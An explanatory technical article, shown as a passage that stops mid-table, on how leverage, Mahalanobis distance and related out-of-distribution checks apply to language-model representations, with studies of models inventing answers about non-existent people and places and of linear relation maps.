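# Detecting extrapolation in a model's representation space with leverage, Mahalanobis distance and convex hull tests

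## What does it mean to extrapolate inside a representation space?

Extrapolation is prediction for a case outside the range of the cases a model learned from. Children between five and ten grow about six centimetres a year, and a straight line fitted to their heights predicts that a forty-year-old will be more than three metres tall. Nothing in the calculation shows that this prediction is worse than the others. Applied statisticians therefore compare a new case with the data used to fit the regression before they trust the prediction. Neural networks can go wrong in the same way, but they compute with learned vectors of several thousand numbers, so nobody can see at a glance that a case is out of range. One can run the statisticians' checks on these vectors with some changes, but it is much less clear that the checks still identify the bad predictions.

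Suppose somebody asks a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, for the native language of Ha Songmin, an invented person. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) used a name generator to create the name for their experiments in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* and checked that the public database Wikidata had no entry under it. When they asked about Ha Songmin's citizenship, Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, put South Korea among its top three completions for at least five phrasings of the question. Korean would be the natural answer to the language question too. The model has learned from examples of real people how names go with countries and languages, and it applies that relation to a person about whom its training data presumably held nothing.

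### From a name to a vector

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of activations that encodes the text up to that point. This vector is a representation, which some authors call features or a hidden state. Its individual entries rarely mean anything to a human reader, so we can't spot extrapolation by looking at them, the way we can see that forty is more than ten.

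A name usually spans several tokens and a mid-sized model has about thirty layers, so a researcher has to choose which token's vector to use for the person, and from which layer. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses the vector of the name's last token at an intermediate layer. A token's vector can draw only on the text up to that token, so no earlier token's vector can reflect the whole name.

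The choice of layer is a compromise, because early layers have not yet added what the network has stored about the person, and in late layers the vector is increasingly used to predict the next word. Hernandez and colleagues studied the relation between an athlete and a sport in the model GPT-J. They could get the answer from the name's vector with a simple map at layers 7 to 17, but the map's agreement with the model dropped sharply after that. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, also used the last token, and found that the signals in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, best separated familiar from unfamiliar names from about layer 9.

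Studies differ in where they read the vector. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, averaged the vectors of all the name's tokens at the middle layer. Distances computed from different vectors may not agree, even for the same person in the same model.

The last token of the name, where the check is usually made, may also be the wrong place to check for invented people. Saynova and colleagues corrupted the name's representation, restored the network's internal states piece by piece, and recorded which pieces brought the original answer back. The middle layers at the last token of the name were decisive when the model had memorised the fact, but no single position was decisive when it answered from a superficial cue, such as the sound of the name. A check at the last token therefore covers the place where recall happens, but the answer about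 Ha Songmin may depend a good deal on computation elsewhere.

### A relation as a regression

A fact such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" has a subject (Miles Davis), a relation (plays the instrument) and an object (trumpet). Write **s** for the subject's vector and **o** for the object's vector, which researchers read in a late layer, close to the model's output. A relation map is a function that takes **s** to **o** for one relation, and the simplest useful one is affine:

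**o** = W**s** + **b**

The matrix W and the vector **b** are specific to the relation and the same for every subject. Hernandez and colleagues call such a map a linear relational embedding (LRE) and find that it approximates the model well for some relations and badly for others.

We can estimate W and **b** by linear regression, using a reference sample of n subjects whose objects are known. The subject vectors form the rows of the design matrix X, with a 1 added at the end of each row so that the fit includes **b**. If each subject vector has d entries, X has n rows and d + 1 columns. The corresponding object vectors form the rows of a second matrix O, and the fit is O ≈ XB, where B holds the entries of W and **b**. Each column of O is fitted by a separate regression on the same X.

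The classical checks for extrapolation use X and ignore O. In *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025) point out that a family of uncertainty formulas used in chemistry and materials science depends strongly on where the training inputs lie and hardly at all on the target values. Suppose we use the same reference people to test a language model on two relations, native language and occupation, and the prompt gives the name before the question. The subject vectors are then identical for both relations, so Ha Songmin gets the same score for both questions, however differently the model handles them.

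The dataset of Hernandez and colleagues has 919 people for native language and between 19 and 994 subjects for each other relation. Since d is in the thousands, X has more columns than rows, and in general infinitely many choices of W reproduce the reference objects exactly. Lu and colleagues picked one by ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients.

The map is a description that researchers fit from outside, and the model itself does not run this regression. Researchers can also fit the map without regression. Hernandez and colleagues computed how the model's output changes with small changes in **s**, and averaged the result over eight examples. A map fitted by regression on the same number of examples matched the model's answers less often. So if a check flags Ha Songmin, it shows that the reference sample provides little information for fitting the map at that point. Showing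 that the model's own computation is unreliable there would require separate evidence.

### The reference sample and the training data

The support of a data distribution is the region of the space where its cases fall. Two supports are easy to confuse here. One is the support of the reference sample, which a few hundred known people outline roughly. The other is the support of the model's training data, which is far larger and covers the vectors of everything the model was trained on. Leverage and related measures describe a point's position relative to the reference sample, but a reader who hears that a name is "out of distribution" will probably think of the training data.

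For most models, nobody outside the company can measure the training data's support. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly assessment of AI developers, lists training data among the topics on which companies are most opaque. The OLMo models and GPT-J are exceptions. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counts how often subjects and objects occur together in Dolma, the open text collection behind OLMo, and in the Pile, on which GPT-J trained. Such counts can show that a name is missing from the text, but they don't give a region of representation space. Finding that region would require running the finished model over its training text, collecting the vectors, and describing the shape of a very large set of points in thousands of dimensions.

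Because the reference sample and the training data have different supports, distance from the reference sample can mislead in two ways. If the sample contains only Europeans, a Korean novelist who appears in thousands of training documents may lie far outside it and still be familiar to the model. An entity can also be absent from the training data while its representation lies inside the region that the data covers, which is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to detect invented people by distance. Ferrando and colleagues use an invented basketball player, Wilson Brown, whose first name and surname are both common. The training data may hold nothing about him, but his vector could still fall in the middle of the vectors of real people, inside both supports.

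### Far away, unknown, or wrong

Much of the confusion about these checks comes from treating three questions as one: whether a point is far from the reference sample, whether the model has learned about the entity, and whether the answer is wrong.

Only the question of distance can be answered by calculation, and even then someone has to choose a measure and a threshold. A point therefore counts as extrapolation only relative to a stated test.

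It is harder to determine whether a model knows an entity. Ferrando and colleagues asked for several attributes of each entity, such as a film's director or a player's place of birth. They counted the entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They concede that a model can guess an attribute of an entity it doesn't know, or miss the attributes they asked for when it does know the entity. A model can also know an entity without knowing a given fact about it. Lu and colleagues list three ways a fact can be missing: the subject may be unknown, the subject may be known but the fact absent from the training data, or the fact may be in the data but the model didn't learn it.

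Whether an answer is wrong depends on facts about the world. An invented person has no facts for an answer to match, and Lu and colleagues count any specific answer about one as an error and accept only refusal as correct.

A model may give a wrong answer for an input whose vector lies close to the reference sample. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, asked BERT, an early Google language model, for the native languages of French-speaking actors. It correctly gave French for Jean Marais but wrongly gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Both men would belong in a reference sample of French film actors, and there is no obvious reason for either vector to be far from the rest, though nobody has measured this. Even the correct answer doesn't show that BERT had stored any facts about Marais, because Jean is a typical French name. For 58%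 of the native-language questions in the benchmark, BERT associated the first name or the surname alone with the correct language, and Poerner and colleagues removed those questions as uninformative.

LeBron James, an American basketball player, may well be far from the French film actors in the same reference sample, but any recent model can identify him and will correctly answer "English". A distance check would therefore raise a false alarm. Ha Songmin may be just as far from the sample, and there the alarm would be justified, but the distance calculation can't distinguish the two cases.

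### The classical checks, and how to score them

The crudest test is to see whether each variable lies within its observed range. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, give a medical example of why this fails. Total cholesterol is a function of the sum of two components, HDL and LDL. A patient with high LDL and low total cholesterol is physically impossible, even when both numbers are unremarkable taken singly. The classical checks look at combinations:

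- Leverage is the variance of a regression's fitted mean at a point, divided by the variance of the noise, and it grows as the point moves away from the data that pin the regression down.
- Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the mean of the data, measured in units of the data's own spread in each direction.
- A convex hull test checks whether a point is a weighted average of the reference points, and counts it as extrapolation if it is not.

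Measuring distance in units of spread can make a large difference. Grasselli and colleagues give the example of a point at the same ordinary distance from two clouds of data, one broad and one tight. Its Mahalanobis distance from the tight cloud is more than three times that from the broad one.

Machine-learning researchers have built many alternatives to these checks, called out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors. Each gives an input a score meant to separate inputs drawn from the training distribution from other inputs. Researchers usually report a detector's performance using AUROC and FPR@95.

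Suppose a detector gives 20 real people from the same population as the reference sample the distances 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and gives four invented people 8.5, 12.5, 22 and 25. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented person gets a larger distance than a randomly chosen real one. The invented person has the larger distance in 8 + 12 + 20 + 20 = 60 of the 4 × 20 = 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

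The detector needs a threshold. A cut-off at 19 accepts 19 of the 20 real people (95%), but it also accepts the invented people at 8.5 and 12.5. FPR@95 is the share of OOD cases wrongly accepted at this threshold, here two out of four, or 50%, and lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". Accepted OOD cases count as false positives because the convention treats in-distribution cases as the positives.

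A detector can have an AUROC well above chance and still have the worst possible FPR@95. If all four invented people had distances between 15 and 16, each would exceed 15 of the real people, and the AUROC would again be 60/80 = 0.75. But the threshold of 19 would accept all four, so the FPR@95 would be 100%.

Neither figure reflects how rare the OOD cases are. Suppose the original detector screens a thousand questions, ten of them about invented people. It stops five of those ten and about fifty questions about real people, so only about one alarm in eleven is justified.

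An AUROC also depends on the labels used to compute it. The same distances have one AUROC for separating invented people from real ones and another for separating wrong answers from right ones, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make a related objection to OOD detectors in general, that being far away in a network's feature space is not the same as coming from a different distribution. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The training task didn't require features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the classifier's representations of dogs fell among those of cats.

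## What does a language model do when asked about an entity it does not know?

A language model asked about something that doesn't exist may decline to answer or make something up, and the wording of the question makes a large difference. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) made more than 60,000 non-existent terms and names, such as "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining pieces of real ones and discarding any result that occurs in Dolma. Six small open models treated these inventions as real in 16.2% of cases when asked directly whether they existed, and in 33.4% when asked what they meant.

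Larger models also answer questions about invented things as if they were real. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, accepted only 3% of a sample of invented technical terms when asked whether they existed, but it defined 35% of them on request. It treated 29% to 36% of invented events, places and creative works as real on every type of question, including whether they existed. Chat products that search the web first often avoid the mistake, because the search finds nothing.

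So a model may deny that a term exists and then, in answer to another question, explain what it means. One possible reason is that some relations need very little computation to produce an answer. If a simple affine map takes subject vectors to object vectors, it will also produce an output for an invented subject, because it is defined at every point of the space and has no special output for "no such person".

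### How to extract a relation map from a model

Hernandez and colleagues derive their map, the LRE, from the model's own computation. Write F(**s**) for the calculation that leads from the subject's vector to the vector from which the model predicts the next word, in a prompt such as "Miles Davis plays the". F is not linear, but close to any one subject **s**ᵢ a linear function approximates it:

F(**s**) ≈ F(**s**ᵢ) + Jᵢ(**s** − **s**ᵢ)

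Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes that gives the change in each entry of the output for a small change in each entry of the subject's vector. Hernandez and colleagues compute it for eight reference subjects. Each time they put the other seven facts into the prompt as examples, which makes the model likelier to complete the sentence with an instrument. Then they average:

W = mean of Jᵢ

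**b** = mean of [F(**s**ᵢ) − Jᵢ**s**ᵢ]

A one-dimensional example shows what the averaging does. Suppose F(s) = 0.75 + 2.5s − 0.25s², and the reference subjects are at s = 1 and s = 3. The tangent lines at those points are 2s + 1 and s + 3, so the averaged map is 1.5s + 2. At s = 2 it gives 5, close to the true value of 4.75. At s = 10 it gives 17, but the true value is 0.75. This is the same kind of error as in the example of the children's heights.

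In practice the averaged W underestimates how strongly the output responds to the subject. Hernandez and colleagues link this to layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors inside the network and so discards information about their length. They correct for it by multiplying W by a constant β greater than 1, which they set once for each model:

LRE(**s**) = βW**s** + **b**

Hernandez and colleagues test the map by applying it to new subjects, passing the result through the model's output layer and taking the highest-scoring token. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which this token matches the model's own top prediction. A map can therefore score perfectly by reproducing the model's mistakes, although they only scored facts that the model got right. In GPT-J, faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the 47 relations. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method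 they tried got above 6%, even though GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies.

They also checked whether the model uses the directions the map picks out. Running the map backwards gives the change to Miles Davis's vector that should change the model's answer from "trumpet" to "guitar". Causality is the share of such edits that make the model predict the new object. Across relations, causality correlated with faithfulness at 0.84 when they chose the layer and other settings to make the edits work best.

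*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on a later model, OLMo-3-7B, and found the same spread, with a faithfulness of 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. The capital figure rests on only 24 countries. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layer and β for each relation on the same subjects that they scored.

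High faithfulness can also be easy to achieve. Faithfulness for native language is 92% on OLMo-3-7B, but in a subset of 100 people the model answered "French" for at least 65, so a map that always returned "French" would score at least 65% on that subset. The measure also checks only the first token. When asked which university a person attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, and a map that produces that word gets full credit for each of them.

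The maps may also be less specific than their names suggest. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation in GPT-J. Several maps gave the right object for more than 70% of the subjects of a relation they had not been fitted to. They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "country of X", where X can be a capital city or a national dish. Such a map would give some country for almost any input, which is roughly what we see when a model answers a question about an invented landmark.

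### The SyntHal experiment

Lu and colleagues tested the idea that linear relations make invented answers more likely. Their benchmark, SyntHal, has 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each. They assembled the subjects from lists of name parts, then searched Wikipedia and Wikidata for accidental matches. The search flagged only five of the 3,000 prompts, all about superheroes such as "Captain Lake". They excluded native language because they would have had to assign a language to each invented person, so SyntHal has no direct result for the question about Ha Songmin.

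Four instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters were asked the questions and told to answer each with a single short phrase. Another model classified the replies as refusals or specific answers, and its labels matched a human check on all 200 sampled replies. The hallucination rate for a relation is the share of replies to its questions that were specific answers.

They measured linearity separately, on real subjects. For each relation they fitted an affine map by ridge regression, with penalty λ = 1, on three quarters of the known pairs. On the remaining quarter they computed

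Δcos = mean of [cos(ô, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)]

where ô = W**s** + **b** is the map's prediction. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Δcos is therefore the improvement in direction that comes from applying the map, compared with leaving the subject's vector as it is. In their examples, the country of a landmark scores 0.94 and the chief executive of a company 0.62.

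A map can do well on this measure without telling subjects apart, because if most of a relation's objects point in similar directions, the constant **b** alone can bring every prediction close to them. Lu and colleagues therefore also computed faithfulness, which correlated with Δcos at 0.86 to 0.90 across 28 relations. The maps do use the subject, since they matched the model on 53% to 56% of held-out subjects, while always giving the relation's most common answer matched it on about 20%.

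In all four models, the more linear relations had the higher hallucination rates:

| Model | Correlation with Δcos | Hallucination rate, "short phrase" instruction | Rate with no instruction | Rate when told to admit ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5% | 37.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0% | 26.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1% | 27.2% | 0% |

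Typical invented answers were "United States" for the country of Tedoso Hall and "Scorpius" for the constellation of a star called Bolo-03459. The correlation also appeared in two larger Mistral models. It was 0.90 in the model with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 in the one with 123 billion.

Each correlation is calculated from 15 points, one per relation, so none of them is precise. Resampling the relations gives a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.95 for Gemma. But no single relation produces the result, because when Lu and colleagues left out each one in turn, the correlation never fell below 0.52 in any model. It also held after controlling for prompt length and for how realistic or fictional the invented names looked.

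The result weakens most after controlling for the number of plausible answers. If nearly all the objects of a relation are the same few countries, a linear map will fit the relation easily, and a model can also guess an answer easily without using the map. Lu and colleagues measured this with the effective number of objects, which is small when a few answers dominate. A regression on that number, with a separate baseline for each model, accounts for about 61% of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding Δcos raises this to about 65%, and its contribution is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.088). Δcos remained significant with each of the five other controls of this type, but the effective number seems the most natural measure of how easy a relation is to guess. The data don't show whether the linear map or the short list of likely answers matters more.

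The last column of the table, which is the most important for practice, shows what happened when Lu and colleagues told the models to answer only if they knew and otherwise to say "I don't know". The models almost stopped inventing answers. Relational linearity therefore seems to predict which questions a model will answer wrongly when it is under some pressure to answer, but it doesn't force the model to answer.

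### What happens with real subjects

Lu and colleagues also asked about real people, companies and places, and examined 13,960 answers that differed from the recorded one. About 81% were plausible for the relation, such as a real country when the question asked for a country. The share was higher for more linear relations, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.82. For less linear relations, the models more often produced a name that belongs to nobody. For example, one model gave "Salomon Menuhin" as the father of the violinist Yehudi Menuhin, but Lu and colleagues found no publicly known person of that name.

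When the models did answer, they were also right more often on linear relations. So a model tends to invent answers about unreal subjects most readily on the same relations where it is most reliable about real ones. These invented answers are hard to spot, because "United States" is an ordinary answer to a question about a landmark.

*Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination* (Peng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for pairs of prompts. A linear map takes a model's next-word scores for "X lives in the city of" to its scores for "X lives in the country of". If the map matches the real relation between a city and its country, as it does for Paris and France, a model that newly learns X's city also gives the correct country. Otherwise, the model hallucinates.

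None of this shows that the linear map produces the invented answers. For each relation, SyntHal compares a number measured on real subjects with another measured on invented subjects. Lu and colleagues did not apply the fitted map to the vector for Tedoso Hall to see whether it leads to "United States", and they say they have no direct evidence for the mechanism. Direct evidence would require running the map on each invented subject and comparing its output with the model's answer, then changing the vector to see whether the answer changes with it.

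A relation's score can also hide variation within the relation. The map from products to their makers fits some products much better than others, and separate maps for cars and for software fit slightly better than a shared one. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) found that linearity also depends on the model, the layer and the phrasing of the question.

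### Why are some relations linear?

If linearity does contribute to invented answers, it would help to know where it comes from. There are three main accounts.

The first is frequency in the training data. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.82 in the OLMo models between causality and the average number of times that a relation's subjects and objects occur together. The correlation is 0.66 for subject counts alone and 0.59 for object counts alone. Causality is nearly always over 0.9 when the average co-occurrence count is above a threshold, which is about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. A relation that passed the threshold early in training already had a good linear map then, so the count seems to matter more than the length of training.

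However, a model can recall facts correctly even when it doesn't represent the relation linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars when it had five examples in the prompt, but causality for that relation was only 44%, and the stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. Frequency also complicates the interpretation of SyntHal. A model may answer a question simply because similar questions appeared thousands of times in its training data, and Lu and colleagues could not measure how often each relation appeared there.

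Rohweder and colleagues propose that linearity depends mostly on what the subject's vector already encodes before anybody asks a question. To read this out, they built an "entity lens", which uses averaged Jacobians as an LRE does, but takes them from the neutral prompt "Miles Davis is known for", with other entities of the same type as references. They apply the lens to the difference between an entity's vector and the reference vectors, which ranks every token in the vocabulary, and then check the rank of the model's answer to the actual question. On OLMo-3-7B, a country's capital typically ranks about seventh, and a person's father around five-thousandth.

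This ranking uses no information about the relation, yet it predicts the faithfulness of the relation's LRE with a rank correlation of ρ = 0.7355 over 28 relations. On the same model, counts of documents that mention both subject and object reached only 0.46. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the frequency account, because its strongest evidence concerns causality. In six other models, the lens's correlations were lower, between 0.43 and 0.69. In GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, the simpler method of passing the subject's vector straight through the output layer predicted faithfulness better. The lens's results also depend on the exact prompt, since adding a line break before the name raised its correlation in Qwen3 8B from 0.34 to 0.66.

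The relation between a landmark and its continent is more linear than the lens predicts, presumably because there are few continents to choose from. The relation between a person and their father is less linear than predicted, because nearly every answer is unique. The number of possible answers therefore matters here, as it did in SyntHal.

A further experiment by Rohweder and colleagues suggests how an invented answer might come about. They scale the offset by β as well, and their LRE can then be written as

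mean of F(**s**ᵢ) + β · mean of [Jᵢ(**s** − **s**ᵢ)]

The first term is the average output for the reference subjects, so only the second depends on the subject being asked about. They regrouped the formula into a constant part, which they call the anchor, and a subject part proportional to **s**, then swapped the subject parts between relations. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals named 12 of the 22 capitals with its own subject part, and also named 12 with the subject part from the map for largest cities. The anchor alone named none. For these countries, then, the anchor determines which question the map answers, and the subject part supplies information about the country that can be used for either question.

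If an invented landmark's vector differs from those of the reference landmarks only in directions to which the Jacobians barely respond, the second term in the formula is close to zero and the prediction is close to the average output for known landmarks. The result would be a typical country, such as the United States. This would fit the SyntHal examples, but it is an inference from the formula, and neither group has tested it on invented entities.

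In a third, more theoretical account, *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) study how a one-layer network could store many facts about many subjects. They prove that each subject's vector can hold the sum of all its attributes, which they call a superposition, while a small subnetwork selects the requested attribute. The number of dimensions needed grows with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects, so doubling the subjects adds a fixed number of dimensions.

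They then trained small networks on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether ordinary training leads to this solution. It did when the networks could learn the subject vectors. A linear map for each relation recovered nearly all the attributes. In a stronger test, they froze the trained network, made up a new set of facts and wrote these into the subject vectors. The network answered many questions about the new facts without further training, so it had learned to select attributes in general rather than just storing particular answers.

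Superposition would explain why linear maps work, since a linear map can pick one component out of a sum. It is a weaker explanation of why they work for capitals but fail for fathers, because every relation is equivalent in the theory. The networks' errors are more relevant here. When Ravfogel and colleagues gave a network too few dimensions, about 80% of its errors were true facts about the right subject, but for a different relation. Such a network mixes up stored facts even about subjects it has trained on thoroughly.

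Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear maps could often recover attributes from subject vectors in five pretrained language models, but the evidence from those models is only correlational. The theory also does not cover a name that the network never saw in training and stored no attributes for.

These accounts are compatible. Frequent mentions could lead a model to build up a person's attributes in the vector, possibly as a superposition, and a linear map could then read them out. All the evidence for these accounts comes from real entities or from subjects in the training set, so applying them to unknown entities remains a conjecture.

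### What a useful diagnostic would have to detect

An ideal diagnostic would detect when the subject's vector lacks the requested fact. Relational linearity can't do this, because it gives the same score to the Eiffel Tower and to the invented Tedoso Hall. It can suggest which kinds of question need more caution, but distinguishing real landmarks from invented ones requires some other means.

Moving from relations to individual facts is hard. Within each relation, Rohweder and colleagues compared the entity lens's ranking of each answer with the LRE's ranking. The median correlation was only 0.235, and some relations had negative correlations. One cause was that the model seemed to mistake some names for those of other entities. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top token was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen is known for its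 whistleblowing services. Such a vector contains plenty of information about the wrong entity, so a diagnostic that only checks whether the vector looks familiar would not flag it.

The diagnostic would also have to distinguish unknown entities from those that are merely rare. Jung and Gonen found that models refuse questions about rare and non-existent things at similar rates, with a correlation of 0.755 across models and question types, compared with 0.322 for common and non-existent things. A check that responds to rarity would catch many invented answers, but it would also block correct answers about obscure people, and those are probably the people users most need help with.

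Distance checks usually rely on only a small reference sample, and those that use only the subject vectors cannot account for a model inventing countries more readily than chief executives. The alternatives include signals inside the model that respond to familiar names and a plain instruction to admit ignorance, which brought the hallucination rate in SyntHal to between 0% and 3.9%. Lu and colleagues do not report how many questions about real subjects the models would have refused under that instruction. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the models that most often declined to answer questions about invented things also tended to decline more often about real ones. A distance check would be useful if it stopped as many inventions as the instruction does and blocked fewer correct answers.

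## How do leverage and Mahalanobis distance measure extrapolation?

Leverage is defined for a regression. If that regression has an intercept, leverage always ranks points in the same order as Mahalanobis distance, which involves no regression.

Six invented reference points can show how both measures work: (2, 2), (1, 1), (0.5, −0.5) and the same three points with their signs reversed. We can think of them as subject vectors with two entries instead of thousands. Each variable has a mean of zero, and the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.90.

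### The hat matrix

Let **y** be the list of responses at the reference points, such as one entry of each object vector. The design matrix X here has n = 6 rows and p = 3 columns, the two variables and the column of ones for the intercept. Least squares estimates the coefficients as (X'X)⁻¹X'**y**, so the fitted values are

**ŷ** = X(X'X)⁻¹X'**y** = H**y**

H is the hat matrix, which turns **y** into **ŷ** ("y-hat"). Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, credit the name to the statistician John Tukey. Each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the observed responses, and H contains the weights. The i-th diagonal entry of H is the leverage of reference point i. If the response at that point goes up by 1, the fitted value there goes up by the leverage.

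For the six points, the formula for the leverage of a point (a, b) simplifies to

h = 1/6 + (a + b)²/40 + (a − b)²/2

The table also includes two new points, which played no part in the fit.

| Point | Ordinary distance from the centre | Leverage | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±(2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.567 | 2.0 |
| ±(1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.267 | 0.5 |
| ±(0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 0.667 | 2.5 |
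| New point (1.5, −1.5) | 2.12 | 4.67 | 22.5 |
| New point (3, 3) | 4.24 | 1.07 | 4.5 |

The leverages of the six reference points add up to 3, the number of columns in X. In any regression with n reference points and p linearly independent columns, the leverages add up to p, so their average is p/n. No reference point can have a leverage above 1, and if a point's leverage is exactly 1, the fit passes through its response regardless of the other data.

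The reference points nearest the centre, ±(0.5, −0.5), have the highest leverage because they are the only ones where the two variables differ. If we removed both, the remaining four would lie on a line and the regression could not separate the effects of the two variables. High leverage is therefore not evidence that a reference point is wrong, and Hoaglin and Welsch warn against discarding such points automatically.

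### Leverage as a variance

A new point **x** has no row in the hat matrix, but we can put it into the same formula, h(**x**) = **x**'(X'X)⁻¹**x**. Suppose that the relation really is linear and that the responses have independent noise with the same variance σ². The estimated coefficients then have the covariance matrix σ²(X'X)⁻¹. The fitted mean at **x** is **x**' times those coefficients, so its variance is

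**x**' σ²(X'X)⁻¹ **x** = σ²h(**x**)

The leverage of a new point has no upper limit. At (1.5, −1.5), the standard deviation of the fitted mean is √4.67 = 2.16 times that of the noise, compared with 1.03 times at (3, 3) and 0.41 times at the centre. The response at the new point also contains noise, so the variance of the prediction error is σ²(1 + h).

The value at (1.5, −1.5) is high because the regression can estimate the slope in that direction only from the points ±(0.5, −0.5). The new point is three times as far from the origin, so any error in the slope changes the prediction there by three times as much. The variance from that error is nine times as large, which raises the last term of the formula from 0.5 to 4.5.

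Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out cases to set the width of its prediction intervals. *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) also uses leverage, so the intervals can be wider where leverage is high and narrower where it is low.

However, σ²h(**x**) covers only the error that noise causes in the coefficients, assuming the relation stays linear all the way to **x**. With enough children in the sample, the line fitted to their heights could have quite a small σ²h at age forty and still be wrong by more than a metre, because people stop growing. Leverage shows where a prediction depends heavily on the assumed form of the relation, but not whether that form is right.

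### Why the two measures agree

Write **z** for a point's variables without the added 1, **z̄** for their mean in the reference sample and S for their sample covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

MD² = (**z** − **z̄**)'S⁻¹(**z** − **z̄**)

To connect this with leverage, subtract from each variable its mean in the reference sample. The fitted values and leverages stay the same, because the intercept absorbs the shift. But the column of ones is now at right angles to the other columns, so X'X splits into two separate blocks. One is the number n and the other is (n − 1)S. Inverting each block and multiplying by the new point on both sides gives

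h = 1/n + MD²/(n − 1)

Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, proves this differently for the reference points, and the argument from blocks also applies to new points. For (3, 3), the formula gives 1/6 + 4.5/5 = 1.07, as in the table. Since n is the same for every point we compare, the point with the larger Mahalanobis distance always has the larger leverage.

The identity holds only when the model has an intercept. Without one, leverage measures a point's distance from the origin rather than from the mean, so leverage and Mahalanobis distance can rank points differently. The relation maps in the earlier sections include a constant term **b**, so the identity applies to them whenever S has an inverse.

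*Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) gives another way to calculate the distance, using principal components. These are directions at right angles to each other along which the data are uncorrelated. If z_k is the point's displacement from the mean along direction k, and λ_k is the variance of the reference sample in that direction, then

MD² = Σ z_k²/λ_k

The six points have a variance of 4 along the diagonal on which the variables are equal and 0.2 across it. The point (3, 3) has a squared displacement of 18 along the diagonal, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 18/4 = 4.5. The point (1.5, −1.5) has a squared displacement of 4.5 across the diagonal, which gives 4.5/0.2 = 22.5. A small movement in a direction where the data hardly vary can therefore produce a larger Mahalanobis distance than a large movement in a direction where they vary more.

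### Hidden extrapolation

Both variables run from −2 to 2 in the reference sample. A check of each variable's range would accept (1.5, −1.5) and reject (3, 3), although the fitted mean is much more uncertain at (1.5, −1.5). Predicting at (1.5, −1.5) is called hidden extrapolation, because each value is within its variable's range but the combination is far from any point in the sample.

Hoaglin and Welsch predict the strength of ten wooden beams from specific gravity and moisture content. Beam 4 has the highest leverage, 0.604, but is not the most extreme beam on either variable. It is both light and dry, while the other light beams are moist. With two variables we can see this on a plot, but with more variables a point can look normal in every plot of one or two of them and still have high leverage.

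In some applications, most candidate points are hidden extrapolations. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026) describes a search through artificial recipes for alkali-activated slag, a cement substitute. Every ingredient was within its observed range. In one scenario, 139,680 recipes also passed a mass-balance check, but a Mahalanobis distance filter then removed 85,025 (61%) of them.

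Searching for the inputs that maximize a model's prediction makes extrapolation worse, because the search can select any inputs for which the model predicts an extreme value. Ash and colleagues used software to find the patient characteristics that maximized predicted diabetes progression. The resulting imaginary patient had a leverage of 8.62, while the highest leverage among the real patients was 0.18.

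### Where does extrapolation begin?

Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, found no strict rules for setting distance thresholds. The common thresholds give different results for (3, 3), but all those in the table below flag (1.5, −1.5).

| Cutoff | Value for the six points, as a leverage | Does it flag (3, 3)? |
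|---|---|---|
| Largest reference leverage | 0.667 | Yes |
| 2p/n | 1.00 | Yes |
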